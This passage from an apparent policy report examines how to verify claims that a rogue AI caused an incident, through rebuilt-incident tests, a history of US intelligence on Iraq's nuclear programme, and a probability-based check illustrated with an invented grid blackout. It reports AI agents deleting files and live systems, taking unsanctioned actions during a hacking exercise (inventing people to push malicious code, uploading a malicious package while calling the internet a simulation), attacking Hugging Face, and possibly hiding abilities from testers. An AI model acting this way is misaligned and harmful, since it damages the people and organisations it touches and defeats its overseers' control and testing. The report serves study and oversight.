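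Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have to reconstruct the mechanism when a report gives none, and that a wrong reconstruction can misstate the harm. For this case they cite a news story from 24 September, but the government did not release its papers until 23 November. Anyone who rebuilds an incident within weeks of a claim will face the same problem, because key details may not be public yet.

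### What the 108 rebuilds found

Wang and colleagues checked 253 reports dating from January 2025 to October 2026. The sources confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Seven remained unconfirmed. The sources contradicted two, including the story of the deleted Swedish television season.

Reading the sources exposed the television story, which a rebuild might well have supported. GPT-5.6 Luna destroyed files in all 30 repeat sessions of two other rebuilds, one with a badly written clean-up script and one with misleading links between folders. An invented story about a deletion could include either hazard, and a rebuild of it would reproduce the harm just as reliably.

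Wang and colleagues made 108 rebuilds of 96 incidents. The five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, depending on the model, when the hazard blamed for the incident was present, and in at most 1% when it was absent.

The researchers also say that they reproduced the harm in 89% of the rebuilds, meaning that some model caused it at some point in 96 of the 108. In the main runs, at least one of the five current models caused the harm at least once in 57 rebuilds, or 53%. The researchers then worked on the other 51. Older or weaker models caused the harm in 23 of these without any change to the rebuild. In another 16, a model caused it after the researchers revised the rebuild, for example by giving the agent more time or restoring a detail of the product that the report had left out. Many of the reports counted in the 89% describe mistakes that the newest models rarely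 or never make.

The rebuilds help explain why agents cause harm. In 62 of the 72 incidents that did real-world damage, there was no attacker, and the agent missed an ordinary danger while doing its job. In 164 harmful sessions with two of the models, the agent never named the hazard before acting, although in 64 of them it had already read something that revealed the hazard. When the researchers added a warning that stated both the hazard and its consequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 1 of 40 sessions. Every model still caused harm in at least 83% of sessions when given a neutral note of the same length.

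Rebuilding a reported incident could help answer an official who says an AI system turned against its operators. If a plain warning stops the harm in a faithful rebuild, the original was more likely a mistake than defiance. Mistakes do not explain every case, however. In 22 of 49 harmful sessions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified the hazard and went ahead, and no change the researchers tried made much difference.

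### Counting the runs in which nothing happened

In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) study 18 incidents from 2026. They decline to estimate how often agents misbehave, because the record contains only cases that somebody noticed and chose to disclose.

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026, including runs without incidents. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and shut the tests down within about an hour. The institute has found no resulting harm outside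 the tests.

Nobody told the agents to do any of this, but the set-up made it easy. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and not told them to leave outsiders alone. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* points out that the agents did not have to break out of anything, unlike the ones that attacked Hugging Face. A mistake in the instructions also made the exercise look impossible in some runs, but other agents overstepped even though they had what they needed to solve it properly.

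Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The 21% rate for Mythos 5 is therefore less certain than it would be if the 43 runs had been independent. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

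The setting affects the rate so much that accurate figures can make rogue behaviour sound either common or extremely rare. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs. That is about one run in 23,500, compared with one in 12 at AISI. Anthropic was looking for break-ins at real organisations, a stricter standard than AISI's, and in most of its runs the model may never have found a connection or had a reason to use it. Its first search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026.

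Anthropic has since built simulations of these incidents, with results that differ widely from one set-up to another.

| Test | Model | Runs with harmful or unsanctioned acts |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's exercise, live internet | Mythos 5 | 21% |
| AISI's exercise, live internet | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% |
| Anthropic's simulated exercise with no permitted solution | Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Anthropic's simulated exercise with no permitted solution | Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
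| Anthropic's simplified Hugging Face attack | Eight production models | 0% |
| Anthropic's simplified Hugging Face attack | Opus 4.8 variant trained in ways that encourage cheating | 38% |

Mythos 5 behaved far worse in the simulation than on the live internet. One reason is that Anthropic's automated tester was trying to draw out bad behaviour. Another is that in every run where a model did serious harm, it had correctly reasoned that at least part of the situation was fake. A model that would hold back in the real world might therefore look reckless in a rebuilt incident.

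But a model can also use the belief that nothing is real as an excuse. During one of the real incidents, Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation while it uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic replayed parts of that run with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might be real, but mostly carried on. It abandoned that route only after a message told it outright that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet.

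A rebuild that uses a newer model than the one in the reported incident may fail to reproduce something the older model really did. A verifier can often assume that the newer model is capable of the same behavior, because capability usually rises from one version to the next, but propensity can fall, as it did from 82% to 33% between Mythos 5 and its successor.

### What a rebuild adds to a capability check

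Lemieux and Abouzeid separate evidence that an agent acted from evidence of why it acted. A rebuild supplies the second kind. It can show that a hazard leads current models to cause a certain harm, but the event also requires that a real agent met that hazard:

chance of the event = chance that an agent was in the situation × chance of harm in that situation

Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 5% chance that an agent was connected to the damaged system and faced the hazard. With a harm rate of 25%, the chance of the event is about 1.3%. With the Medicare rebuild's rate of 14 out of 15, it is 4.7%. The verifier can learn what was connected to the victim's computers from access records and logs, but not from running models in a laboratory, so no rebuild can raise the chance above 5%.

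When no model causes the harm, the result sets only a loose upper limit on the harm rate, and only for that build. By the Wilson formula, no harm in 15 sessions is still compatible with a rate of about 20%. Another build of the same incident may give a different result. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rebuild 11 incidents from the same records without seeing the existing versions, and only 6 of the 11 new versions matched the old ones on whether the incident repeated. Some of the mismatches could be due to chance, since each version had only a few sessions.

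A model may not repeat what it did even when it is put back in the same situation. In another of Anthropic's real incidents, an internal research model was attacking a company's systems, recognised that the company was real, and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. If a harmful act were that rare, it would not appear in any of 15 sessions about 43% of the time (0.945^15).

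Twelve of the 108 rebuilds did not reproduce the harm with any model. In seven of these, which involve deletions and similar damage, the report includes the destructive command but little of what led the agent to it. Wang and colleagues do not treat such failures as evidence that a report is false, and a verifier should not either.

Large attacks are even harder to rebuild. Wang and colleagues tested only the first step of the Hugging Face intrusion, in which agents with impossible tasks began to ask one another for help. They ran 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 and gave only half of them a key that their task required. A line in the settings mentioned a message board that nobody had told the agents to use, and 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests there. When the line mentioned a read-only page instead, none of the 70 agents posted on the board, although it was still running. These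 results make the reported beginning of the attack more believable. The escape that followed depended on flaws in OpenAI's own systems, which an offline test could not recreate.

Anthropic's simplified version gave models the chance to attack an imitation Hugging Face, and made the hacking easy so that the test measured only willingness. None of Anthropic's production models attacked. An outside verifier running this test in July, before OpenAI confessed, could not have included the unreleased model that carried out most of the real attack, and might have wrongly concluded that AI agents would not do such a thing on their own. A modified Claude attacked in 38% of runs, which suggests how much a model's training can affect the result.

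Among the ROGUE-AI rebuilds, though, differences between rebuilds explain 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between the five models explain 2%. Whoever designs a rebuild can therefore strongly influence the result, and an official looking for a pretext could commission one in which almost any agent would fail. The matched control makes this harder to hide if outsiders can inspect and rerun both versions. Wang and colleagues have published theirs, and running the whole set on another model costs between 54 cents and $47.

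## Judging Iraq's nuclear programme by capability, 1991 and 2003

The United States twice judged Iraq's nuclear programme by Iraq's apparent capabilities, underestimating it the first time and overestimating it the second. Before the 1991 Gulf War, US intelligence agencies thought Iraq was many years from a nuclear weapon, and they missed most of a very large programme. In 2002, most of the agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding that programme, mainly because it had tried to buy aluminium tubes that could be used in a nuclear programme. Iraq was not rebuilding it, and the tubes were almost certainly for rockets.

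### The programme that analysts missed

A uranium bomb needs enriched uranium, in which the concentration of the light isotope, uranium-235, has been raised far above its natural level. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed in a tube called a rotor, which separates the heavier and lighter isotopes. An older machine, the calutron, uses large magnets to bend a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the paths of the lighter atoms bend more sharply. The United States enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb with calutrons but found them slow and inefficient.

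Iraq was pursuing both calutrons and centrifuges. American analysts doubted that it would use calutrons, and most experts expected centrifuges, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*.

An inefficient method can still work if a state is willing to pay for it, as Iraq was. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, put the value of the programme at $5 billion to $10 billion and its staff at about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. They judged that the calutron factory had put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. In November 1990 the US agencies had expected no Iraqi weapon until the late 1990s. The presidential WMD Commission later found in its *Case Study* that this estimate had rested on an absence of evidence, because analysts had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme.

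Iraq had also misled the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, by reporting some of its uranium purchases and hiding others. During the war, coalition aircraft bombed most of the key nuclear facilities. They never attacked the centrifuge research site at Rashdiya because nobody outside Iraq had found it, according to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion.

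When IAEA inspectors first arrived in 1991, Iraqi staff helped them find and measure the declared nuclear material, some of which was buried in pits on farmland. "The initial omens looked good," the IAEA Bulletin (1992) reported. But Iraq had also buried most of the calutron equipment, which it later dug up and moved between sites by convoy. A second team tracked the equipment to military camps, where guards refused them entry. While some inspectors waited at the front gate of one camp, others photographed a convoy leaving by the back, and Iraqis fired warning shots, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme that summer but disclosed it more fully only in 1995, after the official who had run it defected.

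At least one outsider, Gsponer (2001), writes in *Iraq's calutrons* that he concluded in 1979 that Iraq had chosen calutrons for enrichment. However, Iraq did not set up its enrichment office until 1982, and he wrote his report on the subject only in 1995, after inspectors had proved him right. His account suggests that a physicist who took old technology seriously could have suspected calutrons, but it does not suggest that the evidence available in 1979 was strong.

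The discovery also led people to exaggerate how close Iraq had come. In a 2003 interview, Vice President Dick Cheney said he had been told before the Gulf War that Iraq was eight to ten years from a weapon, but that it had turned out to be one or two years away. When the programme ended, though, the calutrons had produced only micrograms of enriched uranium, and one weapon takes more than 20 kilograms by the WMD Commission's figures. The short estimates were forecasts of what the factory would produce once it worked properly.

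### Tubes that could be used in a centrifuge

At the end of 2000, US agencies still saw no major steps towards a new programme. In early 2001, they learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminium alloy called 7075-T6. Albright (2003), a former weapons inspector, later put the number at more than 100,000. Officials abroad seized a shipment, so the agencies could examine the tubes themselves.

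The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuge rotors. The Department of Energy, which has the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were for Iraq's Nasser-81, an 81-millimetre artillery rocket copied from the Italian Medusa. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the Department of Energy. The table gives the main arguments as the WMD Commission describes them.

| Feature | Argument for centrifuges | Objection |
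|---|---|---|
| Alloy | Unusually strong for a rocket | Fourteen countries had used it in rockets, and Iraq had declared in 1996 that it did too |
| Dimensions | Similar to two early centrifuge designs | Identical to those of the Nasser-81, including the thickness of the walls |
| Precision | Tighter than a rocket needs | Looser than Iraq's earlier centrifuges had needed, and the tubes would have required reworking anyway |
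| Price | Up to $17.50 each, which seemed high | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a less precise tube |
| Quantity | Enough for a large enrichment plant | Enough for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, more than any country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run |

The walls were a particular problem. The Iraq Survey Group gives the rocket tube's outer diameter as 81 millimetres and its inner diameter as 74.4, so the wall thickness is

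(81 − 74.4) ÷ 2 = 3.3 mm

The CIA compared the tubes with a centrifuge design by the engineer Gernot Zippe, and read the published description as allowing walls of 1.0 to 2.8 millimetres. Even on that generous reading, the tubes were too thick. The other design the CIA cited did have thick walls, but it had never worked beyond a pilot plant. The tubes' narrow diameter was also a drawback. The carbon-fibre-rotor centrifuge that Iraq had built with German help before the Gulf War could enrich four to five times as much uranium as one made from these tubes.

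Even so, every agency, including the Department of Energy, accepted that Iraq could have made a centrifuge from the tubes. This agreement led many analysts, according to the WMD Commission, to treat the tubes as evidence that Iraq was doing so, and the result was a false acceptance.

The CIA also drew confidence from the army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's specialists in conventional weapons, who thought it highly unlikely that the tubes were for rockets. The centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser-81, although the Department of Energy had circulated them in August 2001. In September 2002 a CIA officer proposed obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket, but the agency refused because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges.

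Defenders of the CIA's view also argued that Iraq had behaved as if it had something to hide. National Review quotes a later account in which an Iraqi agent tried to recover the seized tubes by claiming they were for racing-car parts in Lebanon. The story was false, but UN sanctions barred Iraq from buying these tubes for any purpose, so a buyer of rocket parts would also have had to lie.

### The agency's answer and what the invasion confirmed

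UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after four years away. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported to the Security Council on 218 inspections at 141 sites. His published report, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, concluded that Iraq had probably not wanted the aluminium tubes for centrifuges and, separately, that it was "highly unlikely" Iraq could have managed the redesign needed to use them that way.

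Inspectors based the first conclusion on design drawings, purchase records and committee minutes that Iraq had handed over, which showed how the required precision of the rocket tubes had changed since before 1987. They compared these documents with samples and interviews. They based the second conclusion on their judgment of Iraq's industry, which had decayed as skilled people left and machines went without maintenance. ElBaradei also reported that documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq were not authentic. He did not claim certainty, and said the agency would keep investigating the tubes.

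Secretary of State Colin Powell answered him at the same meeting. In *Secretary Powell's Remarks at U.N. Security Council Meeting*, Powell (2003) said a European country had found that Iraq wanted its tubes at least 50% more precise than rocket casings usually are. This was the best technical argument Powell's side had left, and the Iraq Survey Group later investigated why Iraq had wanted such precision.

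It found that a committee of Iraqi engineers had met in 2000 to discuss why the rockets scattered so badly, and had responded by tightening the specifications. They reduced the permitted range for the tube's outer diameter from 0.4 millimetres to 0.1. A production engineer who feared blame for rejected parts made another requirement twice as strict as the rocket needed. According to Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*, specialists outside the CIA had suggested a similar explanation before the war, arguing that unskilled engineers would try to copy a foreign design as exactly as they could.

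The Iraq Survey Group concluded that rocket production was the best explanation for the tubes and that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It found no project to design an 81-millimetre rotor. The former head of Iraq's centrifuge programme said he would have hesitated "a million times" before changing the size of the old design. Former officials had reasons to deny a secret programme, but the group also had drawings and factory records. Just before the war, however, Iraq was making rockets from cruder tubes made in Iraq, so it may never have needed such precise ones. The group attributed the continued foreign orders largely to bureaucratic momentum, which is plausible but hard to prove.

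### How the first mistake encouraged the second

In 2002, analysts worried that they might face another surprise like the one in 1991. The WMD Commission found that the analysts had systematically discounted the possibility that the tubes were for rockets, to avoid being fooled again. The analysts called Iraq's explanation a cover story.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this assumption can matter. Suppose an analyst starts out 80% sure that the tubes are for centrifuges, which is odds of 4 to 1. A rocket programme would order tubes that match its own rocket 90% of the time, and a centrifuge programme would do so by coincidence 3% of the time. The match is then 30 times likelier if the tubes are for rockets:

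4 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.13, or a probability of about 12%

Now suppose the analyst thinks that a secret centrifuge programme would copy the rocket's dimensions half the time, as a disguise. The match is only 1.8 times likelier under the rocket explanation:

4 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 2.2, or a probability of about 69%

The measurements should have changed the analyst's mind, but they hardly matter once the analyst suspects a disguise. Iraq could have disguised centrifuge parts as rocket parts, but it would then have had to build inefficient centrifuges. The former head of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme also pointed out that rockets were a poor cover when sanctions made it hard to import anything.

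Some analysts went further and counted Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets as evidence that they were for centrifuges. That makes sense only if Iraq was more likely to give this explanation if it was false than if it was true. But if the tubes were for rockets, Iraq would almost certainly have said so.

Politicians cited the 1991 inspections more directly. On 5 February 2003 Powell, in *Remarks to the United Nations Security Council*, reminded members that inspectors had at first found no sign of a weapons programme in 1991. In March he added that the IAEA had been days away from clearing Iraq that year. On 16 March, in NBC News' *Interview with Vice-President Dick Cheney* (2003), Cheney said that ElBaradei was wrong and that the IAEA had consistently underestimated Iraq or missed what it was doing.

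The IAEA's record justified some caution, because Iraq had deceived it for years. But the American agencies had missed the programme too, so the record gave no reason to trust them over the inspectors. Inspectors had also found the calutron equipment within months of starting work, with help from a defector. The IAEA's failure before 1991 was in finding hidden factories, but in 2003 it was judging tubes that specialists could hold and measure. The earlier failure was no reason to doubt those measurements.

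The experience of 1991 may have later misled even the people who uncovered the truth that year. David Kay, Davis's co-author, led the inspection team that found the calutron equipment. Albright writes that Kay's statements about the tubes after the 2003 war contrasted sharply with those he made in September 2002.

Iraq had made the error easier to make. It spent years hiding the remains of a nuclear programme it had already ended, which looked much like hiding an active one.

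### Why being right was not enough

For its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the Senate Intelligence Committee's staff tried to set aside everything learned after the invasion until they had finished analysing the prewar material. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the committee still concluded that the information the agencies had before the war indicated that Iraq's aluminium tubes were meant for rockets.

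Few people outside the government could have known how serious the disagreement was. The classified National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, which summarised the agencies' views and recorded the dissents, reached Congress ten days before it voted to authorise force. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the public version mentioned only that some "specialists" disagreed about the tubes. ElBaradei's public refutation came five months after the vote and less than two weeks before the invasion.

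The Department of Energy also weakened its objection to the tubes as evidence by agreeing that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It cited other purchases and the claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger, evidence the WMD Commission considered very thin. A policymaker could therefore accept the department's view of the tubes and still reach the same conclusion about the programme. One of the department's analysts told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding.

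Most importantly, the decision to go to war did not depend on the tubes. Cheney's case for war also included chemical and biological weapons and the fear that Iraq would arm terrorists. He said in the same interview that even if Saddam Hussein gave up everything the next day, the United States would have to assume he would start again. Inspections could not refute that argument, because it concerned what Iraq might do later. Powell likewise told the Security Council that the question was Iraq's intent, and that more inspectors or more time would not settle it.

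ElBaradei had asked in January for a few more months, calling them a "valuable investment in peace", as UN News (2003) reported. On 19 March the inspectors were still presenting their work programme to the council, according to the Acronym Institute's *A Peaceful Path to Disarmament?* (2003). The invasion began within a day. The refutation may have made it harder for Washington to win support on the council, where several members already opposed the war, but it did not change the American decision. This one case shows that technical evidence can have little force when leaders have other reasons to act and no longer treat the disputed fact as a condition for acting.

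It is harder to say whether the tubes were a deliberately false pretext. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. Senator Jay Rockefeller, who chaired the Senate committee when it finished its review, accused the administration of presenting intelligence as fact when it was "unsubstantiated, contradicted, or even non-existent", as quoted in FAS's *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*. Both can be true, because analysts can be honestly wrong and politicians can still overstate what they were told. A leader who wants emergency powers may likewise find a mistaken report as useful as an invented one.

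### Where the comparison with AI holds

Both mistakes over Iraq could be repeated with AI. Analysts ruled out calutrons because better machines existed, much as evaluators dismissed small language models as too weak for the kind of attack the Toronto worm later carried out. In both cases a poor tool was good enough for someone prepared to work around its limits. The mistake over the tubes was the opposite one, treating a possible use as evidence of actual use. Investigators could repeat it because an AI system could now have caused almost any computer failure.

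The technical evidence in the two cases is much less similar. Competent laboratories measuring the same tube will get nearly the same wall thickness, while a model's score depends on its software, its budget and how hard the testers try. Physical tests can go wrong too, even though the object stays the same between tests. In January 2003, the CIA's contractors spun the tubes to see whether they could survive as rotors, and the first results suggested they could not. The contractors then issued a correction that favoured the CIA's position, but the Department of Energy rejected it.

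Iraq's abilities also changed slowly. US agencies had estimated that it would need five to seven years to make enough material for a weapon, so a careful inspection in March would still have been a good guide in June. By contrast, AI test results went out of date several times in 2026 alone. Iraq's programme could also lose abilities, as it did when one of its centrifuge specialists left the country around 1996 and took his knowledge with him. A trained model, however, keeps its abilities for as long as somebody has the file, and anyone with the file can copy it.

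The closest AI equivalent to the argument about the tubes is an argument about hardware. An engineer can check whether a few television boxes have enough memory for a very large model without knowing how capable the model is. Most claims about AI break-ins don't include physical details that can be measured like this.

An official could still cite a past mistake about AI, as Cheney cited the one made about Iraq in 1991. Experts who had said in March 2026 that no AI system could take over a company network would have looked wrong by April, and the official could bring this up the next time those experts doubted a claim. But their mistake would not be evidence that an AI system had carried out the attack the official was describing.

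## How a verifier could run the check, and what it risks

UN inspectors could test the American claim about Iraq's aluminium tubes because it concerned a particular object and use. "A rogue AI is attacking the country" is too vague to test, so a verifier first has to turn it into several narrower claims. Engineers do something similar for dangerous machinery when they write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

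### The inability argument

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could make such a case about hacking with an *inability argument*, which holds that a system could not do the harm even with its safeguards switched off. The template starts from the claim that releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then breaks that claim into smaller ones until a test result can support each. It also lists eight objections, called *defeaters*, that could defeat the argument.

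| Step in the developer's argument | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| List the attacks that matter, each with an attacker, a method and a target | Governments may keep some attack methods secret |
| Choose test tasks that stand in for each attack, and set a pass mark | Testers under commercial pressure may choose tasks the system does badly; combined scores may miss real abilities |
| Show that the system fails even when testers try hard | Attackers may have better tools, or better training data; the system may hide its ability |
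| Watch for new kinds of attack after release, and withdraw the system if one appears | Harm may come faster than the response; the developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a product |

Goemans and colleagues recommend starting with the easiest dangerous attacks, because a system that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. A verifier can apply this reasoning in reverse and immediately pass the claim on this check if some system has already done something harder than the claimed act.

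The template needs two changes before it can serve as a capability check. It covers one system, which the developer can test, but a verifier who wants to say that no AI could have done something has to cover every existing system. It also addresses only whether the AI system makes a human attacker more effective. Goemans and colleagues left attacks by AI systems acting alone to later work, because the ability to carry them out was still speculative in 2024.

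They also treated each claim as simply true or false, and suggested that someone should add probabilities. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) did this by having language models play a panel of experts and estimate how likely each defeater, or objection to the argument, was to hold. The estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of the eight defeaters, and 19% for the eighth, that a model would scheme to hide its ability from testers. These are rough numbers from early 2025, and the researchers expect more work on the argument to remove most of the objections.

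Their arithmetic has held up better. They took a fragment of the argument with seven independent parts, all of which had to hold, and found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each part (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). A verifier seems to have an easier job than a developer because one missing ability is enough to rule out a claimed attack, but showing that the ability is missing takes its own inability argument, with the same kinds of doubtful parts. A verifier can therefore seldom put the chance that an AI has any one ability close to zero.

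When AISI first planned its work on safety cases, it thought that arguments from capability tests were enough for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of control, because existing models lacked the abilities needed. In December 2026, nobody could make that argument about hacking in general. A verifier can argue only that a model cannot perform particular acts, so the exact wording of a claim matters a great deal.

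### Six steps and an invented blackout

The procedure runs as follows:

1. Fix the exact claim.
2. Split it into links that must all hold.
3. Match each link to the newest relevant test.
4. Allow for abilities that the tests missed and for systems that outsiders have not tested.
5. Check physical limits such as memory, electricity and time.
6. Compare the result with logs and other evidence from the event.

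In this invented case, a government announces that a rogue AI has spread to thousands of machines and shut down the national power grid. The government asks the legislature for emergency control of every data centre and communications network in the country.

The verifier should start by getting the government to state in writing which machines were affected, since when, which AI system was involved if anyone knows, and what "shut down" means. The AI might have operated the switches itself, or engineers might have cut the power as a precaution after finding an intruder in their office computers, which would have taken the intruder far less ability. An agent that the grid company used might not have needed to hack anything. Bollinger and colleagues describe a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025, decided to delete and rebuild the live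 system, and caused a 13-hour outage.

Suppose the government insists on the most dramatic version, in which the AI broke in from outside and operated the equipment. The best evidence on whether an AI could operate the equipment comes from *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). *PLCBench* connected agents to real industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery, and simulated the machinery itself. In 75 of 240 runs (31%), the agent caused and sustained the harmful physical condition it had been assigned. In 62 others, it changed something that mattered to the machinery but could not sustain the harm. Another 98 runs ended before the agent could read any valid data from the controller.

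The agents in these tests started with a connection to the controller, but a real attacker would first have to get one. *SoK* (2026), a review of how AI changes the risks to critical infrastructure, finds that moving an attack from office computers to industrial systems still depends on understanding the physical process and the site's engineering.

| Link | Nearest public evidence | Chance that some system could do it (invented) |
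|---|---|---|
| Break into ordinary machines | Agents took over simulated company networks and broke into Hugging Face | 0.9 |
| Install working copies and spread to thousands of machines | The Toronto worm copied itself to 62% of a small, undefended network | 0.8 |
| Get from a power company's office network to the one that runs its equipment | Mythos Preview completed a simulated industrial attack in 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's tests | 0.7 |
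| Turn that access into a lasting physical effect | 75 of 240 runs by Zhou and colleagues | 0.3 |
| Do this at enough sites at once to black out the grid | None of the tests above | 0.1 |

Each probability covers every existing system, tested or not, so it already includes the allowances from step four.

The 0.3 in the fourth row is a guess at how likely the ability is to carry over to real power equipment, which has safety devices and engineers watching it. It is unrelated to the 31% that Zhou and colleagues measured. In their laboratory, at least one agent succeeded with every combination of controller and machinery, so the ability certainly exists there.

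### From five links to a verdict

If the links are independent, the chance that some system could do everything is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.1 ≈ 0.015, or 1.5%

The links are almost certainly not independent. A system that could black out a grid at many sites at once would be exceptionally good at hacking, so it could surely break into ordinary machines too. In the extreme case, any system that can manage the hardest link can manage all the others, and the whole chain has the same chance as that link, 10%. It can't be higher, because a chain is never more likely than its least likely link.

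Barrett and colleagues calculate the lower limit by adding up the doubts about each part and subtracting the total from 1. Here the doubts come to 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 2.2, which is more than 1, so the lower limit is zero. The true figure could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 10%. Since hacking abilities tend to go together, the top of that range is more realistic than 1.5%.

Multiplying would be correct if each number applied to a system that had already managed the earlier links. But then the last number should probably be higher than 0.1, because a system that got that far would have proved unusually capable.

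These figures concern only capability. The worked example near the start of the report put the chance that a capable system had acted on its own at 10%. With the same assumption, the claim's probability develops like this:

| Chance that some system is capable | Before any evidence | After evidence 5 times likelier if the claim is true | After evidence 1,000 times likelier if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
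| 1.5% | 0.15% | about 0.8% | about 60% |
| 10% | 1% | about 5% | about 91% |

If the government's story has a 1.5% chance of being true, the verifier can call it implausible and advise the legislature to refuse the powers unless much stronger evidence appears. At 10%, the verdict should be "unproven", because the story is still probably false but plausible enough to need an urgent investigation. A verifier who doesn't know how closely the links are correlated has to choose "unproven".

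A verifier could also easily abuse multiplication to make almost any claim look impossible by splitting it into enough links. Five links at 0.8 each give 33%, and twenty give about 1%. Barrett and colleagues noticed the same problem in safety cases, where a more thorough argument can score lower just because it has more parts. Quoting the weakest link's probability beside the product makes this abuse easier to spot.

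The chain also covers only one way a blackout could happen. If the government later says that engineers cut the power themselves, the last two links no longer apply, and the verifier has to start again with a new and much more plausible claim.

### Time, electricity and records

Physical limits can sometimes settle a claim without an argument about percentages. Growing from one copy to about 4,000 takes 12 doublings. At the Palisade researchers' figure of 30 to 60 minutes per replication, that could take 6 to 12 hours on well-equipped servers that are easy to break into. On household devices, at three days per doubling, it would take 36 days, so a government that attributed an event to thousands of television boxes taken over in one night would probably be wrong about that detail.

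A blackout would also hurt an AI that caused it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists electricity, data centres, networks, factories and robots among the infrastructure that an uncontrolled AI system would depend on. Copies of the AI inside the blacked-out area would stop unless they had backup power. If the government says they are still spreading there, it should be able to identify the machines they are running on.

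The logs can show more to some investigators than to others. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, sort investigators by what they can access. A developer can examine its model's weights and training data. A company that uses somebody else's model has its own logs and the instructions it gave the model. An outsider may see only the system's inputs and outputs, which support much less confident conclusions. The legislature in the example would be an outsider, and there is no standard procedure for getting evidence from an AI developer.

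On the first day, the verifier should ask everyone involved to preserve their records. Some of the most useful evidence, such as the full text a model was working from when it acted, may last only moments unless someone saves it.

Running thousands of copies of a capable model also takes a great deal of computing power, so someone must be paying for it or having it stolen. Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking for odd bills and unusual purchases of computing power. They give little weight to signs that an intruder worked around the clock at inhuman speed, because these are easy to imitate, which makes them weak evidence for an official's claim of an AI attack.

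### What the method offers

The check's main advantage is speed. L3Harris took 17 days to publish its explanation of the November ground stop, but a legislature asked for emergency powers might have to vote the same evening. A check can be that fast only if most of the work is done beforehand. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* emphasises that engineers keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until the system is retired. Somebody could maintain a list of common links in the same way, with the latest test result for each, and apply it to a new claim within hours.

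A verifier also doesn't need secret logs to run the check. Even if the government classified its own records of the blackout, test results that other people had already published would still be available. A journalist, an opposition politician and a foreign university could all work through the same five links and argue openly about the numbers.

A failed check puts the burden of proof on the government. Officials often have good reasons to keep evidence about an attack secret. But if they ask for extraordinary powers because of something no known system can do, the legislature can reasonably insist on seeing the evidence, in private if necessary.

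Finally, people who invent a story may get its technical details wrong. For example, a claim that one of the largest models is running on a few smart ovens would quickly discredit its source. But honest accounts can also contain mistakes, as OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face attack probably did.

### What could go wrong

A verifier might dismiss a true claim while an AI system is still spreading. The 10% ceiling in the blackout example is only as accurate as the guess about the weakest link, and several such guesses would have been badly wrong in 2026.

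The best protection is to separate the question of whether the claim is true from the question of what to do about it. If p is the probability that the claim is true, a measure is worth taking when

p × harm it prevents if the claim is true > (1 − p) × harm it does if the claim is false

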